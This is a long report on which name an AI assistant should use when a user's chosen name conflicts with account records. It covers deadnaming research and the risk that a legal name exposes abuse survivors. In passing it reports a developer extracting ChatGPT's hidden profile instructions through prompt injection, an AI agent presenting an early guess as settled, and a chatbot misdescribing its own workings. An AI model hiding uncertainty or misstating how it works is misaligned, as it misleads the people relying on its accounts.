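# Which name an AI should use when a person's chosen name conflicts with account records

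## Which names an AI system holds for one person, and how they conflict

An AI assistant often has more than one name for the person using it, and the names may not match. For example, a user whose account and payment card both carry the name Daniel Reyes might open a conversation with "I'm Maya". Within a few minutes, the assistant may need a name to greet this person, draft an email for them, fill in a form and look up an order.

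Offices with paper files also had to deal with conflicting names, but a clerk usually has one record in view. A conversational assistant may draw on half a dozen sources at once, and it then writes the sentence in which the name appears. A wrong choice is often trivial, but it can distress someone by using a name they have given up, or help a violent former partner find them.

### Where the names come from

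Before each reply, an AI assistant product combines text from several places into one long text and passes it to the language model, the program that generates the reply. Nearly every name the model uses for a person comes from this text.

The most direct source of a person's name is the current message. "I'm Maya" is a name request, meaning a statement of the name a person wants others to use that doesn't ask for access or powers. People also give names indirectly, in a pasted résumé or an email signature. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study of whether ChatGPT's answers vary with the user's name, showed ChatGPT storing a name for later chats whether the user stated it or only implied it. Pi, a chatbot from the company Inflection, asked everyone for a first name.

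Users can also type a nickname into their settings. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new customization options are exactly what I've been waiting for* reported that a box labelled "What should ChatGPT call you?" arrived in January 2025. The blogger Metehan published the text that gives the model this nickname, which is the line "Preferred name: Metehan" in a profile that accompanies every conversation. The profile comes with an instruction to acknowledge its contents only when a request relates directly to them. The software developer Simon Willison's *Prompt injected OpenAI's new Custom Instructions to see how it is implemented* had published almost the same wording in 2023, when OpenAI launched custom instructions, which a user writes once for all chats. Read literally, the instruction would keep the nickname out of most replies, although the user supplied it so that the model would use it.

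The system prompt is text that a company gives the model before the conversation, and it often includes account details. For example, a shop's support assistant might start each session with a line naming the customer as Daniel Reyes. ChatGPT can also receive account names. Schneier (2025), in *What LLMs Know About Their Users*, reprinted parts of ChatGPT's profile of Willison, including an entry that he had not indicated a preferred name but that the name on his account was Simon Willison. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* confirms that ChatGPT may use the account name when the setting for past chats is on. That name carries little authority, because OpenAI requires only that the field be filled in with at most 96 characters and no numbers.

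In AI products, memory means facts about a user that the product stores and supplies to the model in later conversations. A name is the first example in OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?*, and Eloundou and colleagues found that names were what ChatGPT remembered most often. An old name can stay in memory even after a correction. OpenAI's *Dreaming* says saved memories go stale and eventually become wrong, and it introduced a system meant to fix this by rewriting memory in the background from past chats. In OpenAI's example, the system changes a trip to Singapore from the future to the past tense once the trip is over. A change of name looks harder to handle, because years of earlier chats may still contain the old one. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that came from it, and deleting the memory leaves the chat in place. The "Don't mention this again" option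 reduces later references but does not remove the source.

A billing record holds the name on the payment card because a payment may fail if the name doesn't match. The model doesn't need that name, but a product may copy it into an account or a public profile, and from there it spreads to other places.

Uploaded documents such as leases, payslips and school certificates give the assistant whatever names they contain, as do tool results when it searches a mailbox or queries a database. The number of these sources is growing. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, users became able to connect an Experian credit report in September 2026 and iCloud mail and calendars in October. A mailbox or credit file can easily contain names that its owner stopped using years ago. Anyone who signs in to another company's product with a ChatGPT account now also shares their name, email address and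 any profile picture with that product.

The model receives all these names as words in the same text. Some have a label such as "Preferred name" and others have none, depending on what the developer wrote. Users also can't count on the assistant to point out a conflict. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) tested conflicting instructions rather than names, and found that models given two incompatible personas stated the incompatibility in only 7% of ordinary task replies.

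### Kinds of name, and why they differ

Much of the confusion comes from treating "real name" as one kind of name. The table separates six kinds and applies each to the user who wrote "I'm Maya".

| Kind of name | Meaning | In the Reyes case |
|---|---|---|
| Legal name | The name a state recognises for a person, as on a passport or civil register | Unknown. The user may have changed it before the bank reissued the card |
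| Record name | The name in an account, billing, employment or medical record, which may or may not be the current legal name | Daniel Reyes |
| Chosen name | The name a person asks others to use, whatever the reason and whether or not it has legal standing | Maya |
| Deadname | A former name that a transgender or non-binary person no longer uses; deadnaming means calling them by it | Daniel, if the user has transitioned, which the message does not show |
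| Pseudonym | A name that keeps a person's words or actions apart from their legal name | Maya, if the user writes or performs under it |
| Durable pseudonym | A pseudonym that someone keeps over time, so that it gathers a reputation and a platform can sanction it | Maya, if the user has published under it for years |

Two of the six are certain, and the other four depend on facts about the user's life that the assistant does not have. Maya may be transgender, as many readers will assume. Clark University notes that people mostly use the word "deadnaming" when talking about trans and non-binary people, but that many other people change their names too.

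The software developer ntietz (2023), in *OpenAI fixed their unsafe policy around names*, gave other reasons a person may need to change an account name after discovering that OpenAI offered no way to do so. Someone may have left an abusive partner whose surname they had taken, or may want to evade a stalker. OpenAI added the option for its developer accounts within a month. Some novelists and performers work under names that don't appear on their bank cards. Migrants may find that their name has several spellings in the Latin alphabet, so that a woman who signs herself Yulia holds a passport in the name of Iuliia, or that a database has swapped their family name and given name. Eloundou and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by the hiring-software company Greenhouse in which 19% of job applicants had changed their names over concerns about discrimination. Names can also conflict because someone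 uses a nickname, such as Bob for Robert, or because a clerk made a typing error.

Marriage and divorce can leave a person with records under several surnames, which can confuse even an AI system assigned to investigate them. In a test case from *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026), an AI agent had to establish a woman's birth name from sources that disagreed. It settled early on Prevett, which was correct, but it treated that guess as established and searched for more mentions of the name without explaining why another source gave Robertson. A revised query for the chronology of her names showed that Prevett was her birth name, Dunford came from her first husband, and Robertson came from her second.

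That agent had a eulogy to read, but an assistant told "I'm Maya" usually has nothing comparable, and the possible explanations call for different handling. A person who has transitioned often wants the old name gone. A novelist may be content with both names and want only the link between them hidden. Someone fleeing an abuser may be endangered if the new name is revealed, because the abuser already knows the old one. Someone who just goes by a nickname, like Bob, will not mind either way. Daniel Reyes may also be a real person whose wife, Maya, is borrowing his account for the evening. In all of these cases, the assistant sees the same thing, two first names in the same text.

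### Four uses of a name

An assistant often doesn't need the explanation, because the names conflict only when they are used for the same purpose. A system of this kind uses names for four purposes.

Addressing a person means using a name when speaking to them, as in "Thanks, Maya." In English the assistant can usually leave the name out, because "you" is enough. The choice affects nothing outside the conversation.

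The assistant may also name the user to other people, such as when it drafts an email to the user's colleagues, writes a handover note for a human support agent or puts a byline on something the user publishes. Using the wrong name here can cause exposure, which means revealing a name the person wanted to keep private or a link between two names they wanted to keep hidden. In 2023, Ntietz pointed out that a shared link to a ChatGPT transcript could include the account holder's name.

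Institutions use formal identification to tie a document or a decision to one person. On airline tickets and tax forms, for example, the institution decides which name it will accept.

The last use of a name is to find a record, but names make poor search keys because they change and people share them. *OSynth* (2026), a simulated workplace for testing software that follows meetings, shows how a designer can avoid relying on names for this. Every simulated employee has a full name, an identification number and, in some cases, a nickname with a setting for how often colleagues use it. People in the meetings use whichever name comes naturally. *OSynth* attaches summaries, emails and task lists to the number and never uses the nickname as a key.

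On this view, the Reyes case involves less conflict than it seemed to. The assistant can write "Hi Maya" while the card payment goes through under Daniel Reyes, because the greeting doesn't affect the payment. The names conflict only when both could fill the same use, for instance if the user asks for a tax form and the assistant has to decide which name to enter for the taxpayer.

Conflicts also arise when a product uses one name for several purposes. In a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *Plug-ins I create say they're created by my deadname*, a user complained that their published plug-ins displayed a deadname, even though everything in their account carried their preferred name. They could find the deadname only in their payment information. Another user advised them to change the name on the card, but the poster had already recognized that a payment under any other name would fail. A public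 credit does not need to match the name on the card, and a second thread, *Allow editing of the GPT Builder Profile display name*, asked OpenAI to separate the billing name from the public one so that creators could keep their legal names private and publish under pen names or brands.

Both threads are users' own accounts of what happened, but they fit OpenAI's guidance that a creator's public profile can include their name and that verifying it can involve billing details. OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* gives 11 December 2026 as the standard date for retiring custom GPTs, the user-made versions of ChatGPT to which these profiles belong. Whatever replaces them could also copy a name from the nearest available record.

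Some products already keep two name fields. Quick, an assistant from Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, has one for a full name and another for an optional nickname. Claude accounts have a "Full name" box, according to Anthropic, and Guideflow's *How to set the name Claude uses for you in Claude.ai* describes a separate box for what Claude should call the user. Two fields still have to cover four uses, so the designer must decide which uses each field covers. In Perspective's *Profile Setup*, the full name is used for formal purposes and also shown to teammates. If Maya had entered Daniel Reyes there to match a contract, her colleagues would see Daniel.

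### ChatGPT's use of names in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, ChatGPT users began to complain that it was calling them by names they had never given it in a chat. NDTV's *ChatGPT's "Creepy" Behaviour Irks Users* (2025) collected several complaints, including one from Nick Donbos, a developer who hated the behavior and had been trying to turn it off. About a week earlier, OpenAI had upgraded ChatGPT's memory to draw on past conversations. Some users suspected a connection, but NDTV reported that the cause was unclear. The project-management specialist Ricardo Vargas (2025) relayed reports that ChatGPT used the names even with memory turned off, which the upgrade would not easily explain.

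In a more specific forum complaint from that year, *Stop using my personal name*, a user wrote that ChatGPT had suddenly started putting the name from their billing account, including the full name, into chats, code and documents, and that they could find no setting to prevent it. When they asked ChatGPT about this, it replied that the name was part of how their workspace was set up. Neither explanation is strong evidence, because the user was inferring the source and chatbots often describe their own workings unreliably. OpenAI now says that ChatGPT may use the account name, which makes the complaint believable but doesn't prove which record the name came from. The user objected to the name appearing in code and documents as well as in greetings, and anyone who receives those files can see it.

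In 2026, users complained about how often ChatGPT used their names. Keverenge (2026) reported in *ChatGPT didn't want to address users by name* that some users objected in September that ChatGPT opened nearly every reply with their name. After the release of GPT-6.2 in late November, users complained of the opposite. One user counted six conversations in which ChatGPT never used their name, although it had both the name and their preferences. When others asked why, ChatGPT answered that it had instructions to avoid names unless a user explicitly requested them. In one case it used generic pet names while still remembering the nickname the user preferred. OpenAI's Justin Bleuel then announced a fix, explaining that the company had asked the previous model to use names less often and had "overcorrected".

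Bleuel's admission confirms that an instruction from OpenAI caused the drop in name use, and it shows how much one such instruction can change behaviour across a whole product. But it doesn't establish which name ChatGPT picks when the account name differs from the one the user gives. If ChatGPT had favoured the account name, the user who wrote "I'm Maya" would have seen "Daniel" at the top of nearly every reply in September, and probably no name at all in late November.

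## What being called by a former name does to people

Most of the ChatGPT users who complained in 2025 and 2026 found the use of their names creepy or irritating. Being called by a deadname can hurt far more, and the research on its effects mostly concerns transgender people, many of them teenagers or young adults. The larger studies compare people's mental health by whether they can go by a chosen name or have it on their documents, not by how often they hear a deadname. People who can use their chosen name usually report better mental health, though a large clinic study found no such difference. None of this research can show how much of any difference comes from the name itself.

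### Chosen names in daily life

In *Chosen Name Use Is Linked to Reduced Depressive Symptoms, Suicidal Ideation*, Russell, Pollitt and colleagues (2018) studied 129 transgender and gender-nonconforming people aged 15 to 21 in three US cities. The researchers asked the 74 whose chosen name differed from their birth name whether they could go by it at home, at school, at work and with friends. They then checked whether people who could use it in more of these settings scored lower on questionnaires about depression, suicidal thoughts and suicidal behaviour.

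After adjusting for personal characteristics and for support from parents, friends, classmates and teachers, the researchers found that each additional setting where people used their chosen name was associated with a depression score 5.37 points lower, a score for suicidal thoughts 29% lower and a score for suicidal behaviour 56% lower. These percentages describe the severity of the thoughts and behaviour, not the number of attempts. The estimates are imprecise because the study included so few people. For suicidal behaviour, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) runs from 22% to 75% lower.

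The researchers found a similar pattern when they looked at home, school and work separately. Using a chosen name with friends did not predict mental health once the researchers adjusted for support from close friends. That may be because most of the young people could use their chosen names with friends, so there were few others to compare them with.

In its press release, UT Austin (2018) gave different numbers from the paper, reporting 71% fewer symptoms of severe depression, 34% fewer reported thoughts of suicide and 65% fewer suicide attempts. These figures compare young people who could use their name in all four settings with those who could use it in none, but they do not follow from the paper's figures. For thoughts of suicide, the paper's 29% reduction per setting would compound to about 75% over four settings, not 34%. The comparison group was also tiny. In *Supportive Policies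 for the Health of Transgender Youth*, a set of slides on the same data, Pollitt counted 34 people who could use their name in all four settings and apparently only four who could use it in none. The paper's per-setting figures are therefore the better ones to quote, together with their wide margins.

A second analysis of the same 129 people, *Predictors and Mental Health Benefits of Chosen Name Use Among Transgender Youth* (2021), looked at home, school and work in more detail. Being able to use a chosen name was associated with large reductions in negative outcomes and smaller improvements in positive ones. But young people who had a chosen name differed little from those who had none, so any benefit seems to depend on other people using the name.

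### A clinic study that found no difference

*Is Social Gender Transition Associated with Mental Health Status in Children* (Morandini, Kelly and colleagues, 2023) had a larger sample and reached a different result. It used the records of young people referred to the Gender Identity Development Service in London between 2012 and 2016. Two clinicians assessed each patient over at least three one-hour sessions and recorded any mood disorder, anxiety disorder or past suicide attempt, so the results did not rest only on questionnaires completed by teenagers or parents.

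The main analysis of names covered 357 patients aged 4 to 17 diagnosed with gender dysphoria, persistent distress about one's sex or the gender assigned at birth. About 60% had changed their name. Among patients whose birth sex was female, 54% of those with a new name had a mood disorder, compared with 49% of those who still used their birth name. Among those whose birth sex was male, the figure was 46% in both groups. After adjusting for age and birth sex, the researchers found no significant association between changing names and mood disorders, anxiety disorders or suicide attempts. An analysis of all referred patients, with or without the diagnosis, gave the same result.

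This study is serious contrary evidence, although it has weaknesses. Data were missing for many of the 774 patients referred to the clinic, because clinicians had left forms incomplete and some families had dropped out. The record of suicide attempts covered each patient's whole past, so an attempt could have come before the change of name. The study could also have missed a modest benefit. Morandini and colleagues calculated that they had an 80% chance of detecting a difference if the odds in one group were at least 1.7 times those in the other, but they based this on 615 patients, and the main analysis included only 357. A large benefit would probably have shown up, at least for mood disorders, which about half the patients had.

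Morandini and colleagues offered several reasons why their result might differ from Russell's. Their patients were younger, were all attending a clinic, and had probably changed their names more recently, so they may have been facing hostility at its worst. The most convincing reason is that the two teams measured different things. Russell and colleagues asked whether people could go by their name in a given place, which depends on how parents, teachers and employers behave. Morandini's London team recorded whether the patient had started using a new name, which a teenager can do even if everyone at school ignores it. Russell's US sample also showed little difference between young people who had a chosen name and those who did not, so the results conflict less than they first seem to.

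### Names on identity documents

*Gender-concordant identity documents and mental health among transgender adults in the USA* (Scheim, Perez-Brumer and Bauer, 2020) analysed answers from 22,286 transgender adults in a 2015 US national survey. About 11% had both their preferred name and their preferred gender marker on all their documents, and 45% had them on none. Serious psychological distress was 32% less common in the first group than in the second, after adjustment for income, family support, medical transition and other factors. Suicidal thoughts were 22% less common and suicide planning 25% less common, but there was no clear difference in suicide attempts.

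On a distress scale from 0 to 24, people with fully matching documents averaged 7.0 and people with no matching documents averaged 12.2. The gap shrank from 5.2 points to 1.9 once Scheim and colleagues accounted for other differences between the groups, so nearly two-thirds of it was associated with those differences. The associations were also generally weaker for names than for gender markers, so the headline figures may overstate the association for names alone.

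*Legal gender marker and name change* (Restar, Jin and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of transgender adults in Massachusetts and Rhode Island, two states that had made such changes easier. The analysis of names covered 475 people and left out those who did not want to change their name on either their passport or their driver's licence. People who had changed it on both had 64% lower odds of clinically significant depression than people who had changed it on neither, as well as lower odds of anxiety and general distress. The depression result rests on small numbers, with six people depressed in the first group and 43 in the second. People who had changed their name on only one document did not differ significantly from those who had changed it on neither, but their odds of distress were about half as high, so a larger sample might well have shown a significant difference.

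In *Mental health and wellbeing outcomes*, Grant, Amos and colleagues (2024) analysed answers from 1,697 trans people aged 14 to 21 in an Australian survey, separating legal steps from social ones. Those who had legally changed their name or gender marker had distress scores 2.7 points lower on a scale from 10 to 50, and 41% lower odds of suicidal thoughts in the past year. Social steps, meaning a change of name, pronouns or appearance in everyday life, had no significant association with distress, anxiety or suicidal thoughts. However, they were associated with 85% higher odds of verbal harassment and 53% higher odds of having ever been homeless.

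These results do not test chosen names directly, because someone who changed only their haircut and clothes would count as taking a social step. Grant and colleagues think the harassment and homelessness may reflect the period when young people first tell their families and become more visible to hostile strangers. Their result for legal steps agrees with Fontanari and colleagues' earlier survey of 350 trans young people in Brazil, in which those who had legally changed their name were 31% less likely to have anxiety.

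### Why cause remains uncertain

All these studies compare different people, and most rely on a single survey of each person. Such surveys cannot show whether using a chosen name improved someone's mood or whether people in better health were more able to ask others to use one. For example, a severely depressed teenager may put off a difficult conversation with their parents, and a depressed adult may never finish the paperwork for a new passport.

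Family support is an even harder problem, because parents who use their child's chosen name probably support the child in many other ways too. *Predictors and Mental Health Benefits of Chosen Name Use Among Transgender Youth* found that young people who had told supportive relatives about their gender were more likely to be able to use their name at home, and those who had told supportive teachers were more likely to be able to use it at school. Russell and colleagues adjusted for support, but a questionnaire total can miss a lot of what a loving family does. Scheim and colleagues could adjust for family support but had no measure of general social support. In Australia, most states require both parents to consent to a legal name change for anyone under 16, so the young people who had made one were likely to have supportive families.

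Differences in income and medical treatment also make the effect of a name change hard to measure. In the survey by Restar and colleagues, 30% of people who had changed their name on both documents earned at least $75,000 a year, compared with 9% of those who had changed it on neither. The researchers adjusted for income but not for medical transition, which 99% of the first group and 59% of the second had begun. Three-quarters of the first group had also changed their gender marker on both documents, so the survey cannot isolate the effect of the name.

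Studies that follow the same people over time would help. The *Rapid Review of Gender-Affirming Healthcare for Children and Adolescents* describes one in which parents reported that their children's anxiety and depression fell after social transition, at an average age of about seven. But the children changed much more than their names, and the parents who reported the improvement may also have supported the transition. Diary studies get closer to daily experience because they can compare a person's bad days with their better ones. In *Frequency and mental health consequences of microaggressions*, Doyle, Georgiev and colleagues surveyed 39 transgender and gender-diverse people daily for ten days about microaggressions, or everyday slights, which include many things besides names.

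It is reasonable to think that being able to live under a chosen name helps many transgender people, because the two US studies of documents and the US study of young people all suggest it does, and interviews describe how being called a former name causes harm. The size of the benefit is unknown, so it would be wrong to tell a developer that using the right name cuts suicidal behaviour by 56%.

### When a record keeps the old name in use

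Interviews can show how people come to be called by the wrong name and what happens next, which surveys miss. Horton, Forsberg and Lohmeyer (2025), in *LGBTQ+ Students' Experiences of Misnaming in Swedish Secondary Schools*, interviewed 21 young people aged 15 to 25. Some of the accounts described plain bullying. Matti, 16, had thought his classmates were getting used to his new name. Then he passed a serving ladle to a boy in the cafeteria, and the boy thanked him by his old name, slowly and clearly. Matti hid his reaction but felt crushed. Another student, Rowan, had an anxiety attack after a group followed him through the school using his deadname.

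Other cases began with a list. Jay, who was 18, had not managed to change his name in the school's system before he started upper secondary. He told his teachers what to call him, and they were generally very good about it. But the attendance list still had his old name, and one day a substitute maths teacher read it out. Jay did not blame her, because she could not have known. He asked her to come over, explained quietly that his name was Jay and pointed out that nobody else in the school had his surname. She kept repeating, in front of the whole class, that the list had a different name. Jay lost his temper and left the room. He said afterwards that it would have been all right if she had said it quietly.

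Jay's agreement with his teachers was not written down, so it failed as soon as someone relied on the record. School records could also take months to correct. Nico waited two to four months for his new name to reach the school's system. Eris changed her name when she moved schools but still received an email address with the old one. A friend of hers waited about six months, during which his old name appeared on public class lists. Correcting the record did not always solve the problem. Nico's class list changed fairly quickly, but teachers kept using the wrong name, which revealed to his new classmates that he was trans. After another student shouted the old name at him, he felt unable to go to the canteen.

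Horton and colleagues' study shows that an outdated record can undo a correction that everyone in the room had accepted. They spoke to few people and recruited partly through LGBTQ+ organisations, so the study cannot show how common such events are.

Berrian, Exsted and colleagues (2024), in *Barriers to quality healthcare among transgender and gender nonconforming adults*, asked 116 US adults an open question about difficulties in getting health care. About a quarter wrote that medical staff had deadnamed or misgendered them, often on purpose, and that this could continue after several requests to stop. One person said staff refused to use their preferred name during a hospital stay after a suicide attempt. The question did not mention names and the sample was not random, so the result does not estimate how common this is among patients.

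Small interview studies suggest that being called by a former name can keep people away from care. The *Scoping Review of Sexual and Gender Minority Health Research in Ireland* describes one with four transgender participants, in which deadnaming and other bad experiences with mental health providers often distressed people and led them to avoid services.

Another of Berrian's respondents had entered their pronouns under "Preferred Name" because the record had no field for pronouns. Software that used that field to greet people would address this patient by their pronouns.

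### What carries over to AI assistants

None of these studies measured what happens when an AI system uses someone's deadname. The closest evidence comes from the Swedish class lists and email addresses, but even there the worst moments involved a teacher or another student.

The effect sizes do not carry over to AI assistants. Russell and colleagues measured whether people could go by their chosen name at home, at school and at work, where they spend most of their lives and depend on other people. A greeting from a shop's support assistant is a much smaller thing. An assistant also isn't using the name to humiliate someone or impress classmates, so the experience may be less painful than Matti's. However, Jay linked his deadname to past trauma and disliked hearing it from anyone, including his parents, who no longer used it, so for someone like him it may not matter much who says the name.

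Jay's encounter with the substitute teacher applies more directly to AI assistants. An assistant that greets Maya as Daniel because that name is in its system prompt makes the teacher's first mistake, which Jay was ready to forgive. If Maya corrects it and it goes back to Daniel two messages later, it makes the teacher's second mistake. The same can happen if the assistant uses the right name for the rest of the conversation but takes the old one from memory in the next. When a school or clinic uses an AI system to prepare attendance lists or letters, the system may reveal the old name to a whole class or waiting room.

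The evidence also has little bearing on Bob, or on someone who has gone back to a maiden name, and none on people who have changed their name so that an abuser cannot find them. Even for transgender users, it does not support using the chosen name in front of everyone. Skylar, one of the Swedish students, had not come out at school and feared what would happen if she did. Nico told only teachers and close friends, and within a day the whole school knew. An assistant that learned either student's chosen name in a private chat could do the same damage by putting it in an email to a classmate.

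## How a legal name can expose a survivor of abuse

A legal name can endanger someone who has escaped a violent partner if another person sees it next to the name the survivor uses now, or finds it in a place where the survivor had stopped using it. This is true even for a survivor who may not mind the name itself or an assistant greeting them by it.

### Why survivors use other names

Partner violence is common, so any widely used assistant has many survivors among its users. The CDC, the US public health agency, surveyed 15,609 adults between September 2023 and September 2024. The survey found that 34.0% of women, or nearly 43.5 million, had experienced physical violence, contact sexual violence, or stalking by a partner in their lifetime, according to VAWnet, an online library on domestic and sexual violence. More than one in six men had too, according to the campaign group Futures Without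 Violence, which counts 6.7 million women and 2.8 million men affected in the previous year. VAWnet's *National Intimate Partner and Sexual Violence Survey* (2025) reports that 22.5% of women had been stalked, whether by a partner or someone else. The response rate was only 16.5% (CDC, 2025), so the people who answered may differ from those who did not.

The National Network to End Domestic Violence (NNEDV), a US nonprofit that advises survivors and technology companies, gives higher rates of partner violence, at two in five women and one in four men. NNEDV's *For Technologists* uses these rates to argue that survivors are "not a niche population" for any product. These rates match the 41% and 26% in the CDC's *About Intimate Partner Violence*. The CDC changed its questionnaire and procedures for the 2023/2024 survey, so the lower figures from that survey do not show that violence has fallen.

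None of these surveys counted people who hide or use a pseudonym, and most survivors probably do neither. But an AI can't tell from "I'm Maya" alone whether the user is a survivor who does.

Advocates advise survivors to use different names on different accounts. *Securing Devices & Accounts* (NNEDV, 2023) recommends an email account that the abuser doesn't know about, opened only on a device the abuser has not tampered with, and extra email addresses and phone numbers used only to sign up for apps. For purchases, it suggests virtual payment cards in an alias, which are legal in the US as long as the card company has the customer's real details. A 2019 tip sheet from BCSTH, the association of women's shelters in British Columbia, recommends a different username and profile picture for each site, with no full name or birth date in any of them. A survivor who follows all this advice will have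 few matching names across their accounts, which a fraud team might find suspicious.

Some survivors use Facebook even though staying offline would be simpler. The Daily Beast's *How Facebook Exposes Domestic Violence Survivors* (2015) describes a woman whose ex and his friends had stalked her for two years. She said she stayed on Facebook because otherwise she would never hear from many of the people in her life. Another woman joined reluctantly to watch over her teenagers, whose father was still looking for the family and had threatened to kill them.

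### How a name leads to a person

Suppose that Maya, whose account is under the name Daniel Reyes, is hiding from a former partner who knew her by that name. She has moved to another city and joined a pottery class as Maya. She asks an AI assistant to write to the organiser, and it signs the email with her account name. The organiser assumes Daniel Reyes is her formal name and adds it to the members' list on the class website, just above the timetable. The former partner, who searches for the name every few months, can now find out where and when she attends the class.

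A legal name can also lead an abuser to the survivor's chosen name. If a mutual friend sees both names in a shared document and mentions that Daniel now goes by Maya, the former partner can start searching for Maya. The people who pass this on may mean well, and the assistant sees only the document, not the conversations that follow.

*Women, LGBT least safe on Facebook, despite 'real name' policy* (Engadget, 2015) describes a National Network to End Domestic Violence survey of organisations that work with victims. Of those that responded, 99% named Facebook as the social network abusers misused most. Abusers used it to gather information about victims and to contact them directly or through friends and relatives.

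This harm differs from deadnaming because it depends on who else sees the name and is harder to undo. An assistant that calls Jay, the Swedish student, by his old name in a private chat hurts him, but it can then apologise and stop. The same greeting may not harm Maya, but a single email showing her legal name to the wrong reader can expose her. She may not find out until her former partner turns up. Using the right name in the next email does not remove the first one from the organiser's inbox, and if her former partner has already seen the website, she may have to move again. An error rate that is tolerable in greetings is therefore far too high for anything that leaves the conversation.

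### The Facebook cases

The best-documented example predates AI assistants and concerns a 47-year-old woman whom The Daily Beast calls Lily. She said that her former partner had beaten her, broken her ribs and repeatedly raped her two decades earlier. She had been out of touch with him for 18 years, and for seven of those she had used Facebook under pseudonyms. In December 2014 Facebook suspended her account over a pseudonym and asked her to prove her name. When the company refused her pleas to reconsider, she told herself that she might be overreacting and reopened the account under her legal name. Two weeks later her former partner sent her a message saying that she had "become eccentric."

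This is Lily's own account, and nobody has established how he found the profile. But after 18 years of silence, a gap of only two weeks seems unlikely to be a coincidence, and his remark suggests he had looked through her page.

In October 2015 a coalition of 75 advocates and organisations told Facebook that it had in some cases restored suspended accounts under the legal names on users' identity documents, exposing those users to abusive former partners. Handa (2015) reprinted the letter in *Open letter to Facebook about its ‘real name’ policy*, and the digital rights group EFF repeated the claim. Neither is independent confirmation, because the letter's footnote on this danger cites a story in The Daily Beast. The letter's appendix adds personal testimony, some of it from coalition members, but does not prove the claim.

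Engadget found other users who said that Facebook had changed their names for them. One wrote that they had sent in their original birth certificate and a certificate of name change, and that Facebook then displayed the birth name, which they had kept hidden for years. A woman who spoke anonymously said that people from her day job had tracked her down when her profile showed her first and last names, and that she felt unsafe. She switched to her first and middle names and uploaded her driving licence as proof. Facebook told her that it would put her surname back unless she produced other identification, and that she could never change it again. Facebook did not answer Engadget's questions about changing names without consent. These cases also rest on what users said, and neither of these two people described an abusive partner. In each report, though, people handed over a document to show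 that they were entitled to an account, and the company took a public display name from it.

NNEDV told The Daily Beast that a fake identity could help some survivors keep their privacy, but that allowing fake names also gave abusers opportunities to stalk people and made it harder to hold them accountable. That argument was about Facebook's policy as a whole, and is not a reason for an assistant to reveal the name of a particular user who has asked to keep it private.

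### When the abuser can open the account

An abuser may be able to read a survivor's chat even if no text leaves it. NNEDV warns that abusive people may pressure or force a partner to share passwords, accounts and devices. In an interview study, *Slowly, Over Time, You Completely Lose Yourself*, one woman said her partner had demanded her passwords, and another said her partner logged on to her accounts to monitor her. The account owner may not notice. *Safeguarding the “Internet of Things” for Victim-Survivors of Domestic and Family Violence* examined smart home products and found that most did not restrict or record which devices signed in to an account.

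NNEDV gives an example that applies directly to AI products. A survivor gets a payment card under an alias to buy things privately, then adds it to her usual Amazon account. An abuser who can open that account can now see the alias.

An assistant can also expose a survivor by doing exactly what its user asked. Suppose Maya still lives with her partner and writes "call me Maya" in an account they share. The product saves the name to memory, and the next person to open the app sees "Welcome back, Maya". The name could also appear in a chat title, a notification on a locked phone or a weekly email summary. Her partner may learn from it that she has another name or is planning a new life. The assistant would have avoided revealing this if it had called her Daniel throughout.

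Survivors already discuss abuse with chatbots, both general ones and ones built for the purpose. *Same violence, different answer* (2026) cites a review by Poveda and colleagues in which 16 of 36 chatbots designed for domestic violence had no privacy policy. *Introducing a Chatbot to Support Victim-Survivors of Domestic Abuse* points out that most apps assume users have private access to their phones, which some survivors lack. It suggests safeguards such as notifications that the user can switch off, hidden areas within an app and a quick-exit button. An assistant could similarly protect names by letting a survivor use one in a single conversation without saving it or putting it in the conversation's title.

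*Safeguarding the “Internet of Things”* also suggests showing users who has access to their account, which would help them spot an intruder. But if the abuser owns the account, he sees the same list, and it may show him that somebody signed in from the public library.

Deleting a chat may not protect a survivor either. In *New OpenAI Court Order Raises Serious Concerns About AI Privacy and Safety* (2025), NNEDV objected when a US court ordered OpenAI to keep users' output logs, including deleted and temporary chats that survivors might have believed were private. OpenAI says this obligation ended in September 2025. A survivor's own court case is a more lasting risk. Wong (2026), in a presentation for the Canadian project Tech Safety Canada, warned that the other side in a legal case may be able to obtain AI chats, and BCSTH gives similar advice about subpoenas to women who face their abuser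 in court. A custody dispute could therefore reveal a saved name to the abuser it was meant to be hidden from.

### Address confidentiality programmes

Most US states run a programme that hides a survivor's home address. The state issues a substitute address, usually a post office box, and forwards her mail from it. She can give this address to state and local agencies so that her driving licence or voter registration doesn't reveal where she lives.

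Address confidentiality programmes generally do not hide a survivor's name, so people may still be able to find it in public records, listed with her substitute address. California goes further than most states, because members of its Safe at Home programme who change their name in court to escape abuse can keep the new name out of the public file. If a school uses an AI system to write its newsletter and the system takes a survivor's legal name from her child's enrolment record, a former partner can learn which school the child attends and wait outside, even if her home address is protected.

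### How AI output carries a name out of the chat

None of the cases above involved an AI assistant. The routes to exposure below are inferences from how these assistants work, although users have already complained about some of them.

The assistant writes an email's sign-off, but the mail program usually adds the sender's name from the account settings. Maya can check the draft, see "Best wishes, Maya" at the bottom and send it, and the organiser will still see that it came from Daniel Reyes. An assistant that can read the account settings should warn her before she sends it.

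A document can also reveal a legal name through its metadata, the information stored with a file that describes it. In a word-processing document, metadata often includes the author's name, which the software may copy from the account. Comments and tracked changes can include the name too. NNEDV tells survivors who share files with an abusive co-parent to remove the metadata first, because not every app does so automatically. That advice is mostly about location, but it applies equally to names. The ChatGPT user who complained about seeing a billing name in code and documents might not have noticed it in a metadata field.

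Meeting software often labels speakers with their account names and may send the transcript to everyone invited, including people who did not attend. NNEDV's *Artificial Intelligence & Victim Services*, a guide for people who work with survivors, lists audio transcription among the common uses of AI. A summary can connect two names even if nobody in the meeting did so aloud. If a colleague calls Maya by her chosen name throughout and the software lists her as Daniel Reyes, the summary might read "Daniel Reyes (Maya) will send the figures". A model would include both names because that makes it clear to readers who is meant.

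Users who share a chat are thinking about the answer they want to show somebody, so they may overlook the risk that the account holder's name appears on the page or in an earlier message.

Finally, an assistant may send a name to another company without showing the user when it calls an outside tool to search the web, book a table or look up an order. To get a good match, it might search for "Maya Reyes, also known as Daniel Reyes". That would put both names in one line of another company's records, even if the search finds nothing. The tool usually needs one name or none. Wong warned organisations that when they use AI, their data can end up with other companies, which keep it for an unknown time. NNEDV's *The Safety Net Survivor's Guide to AI* warns survivors that most AI tools quietly store what people tell them and that some share it.

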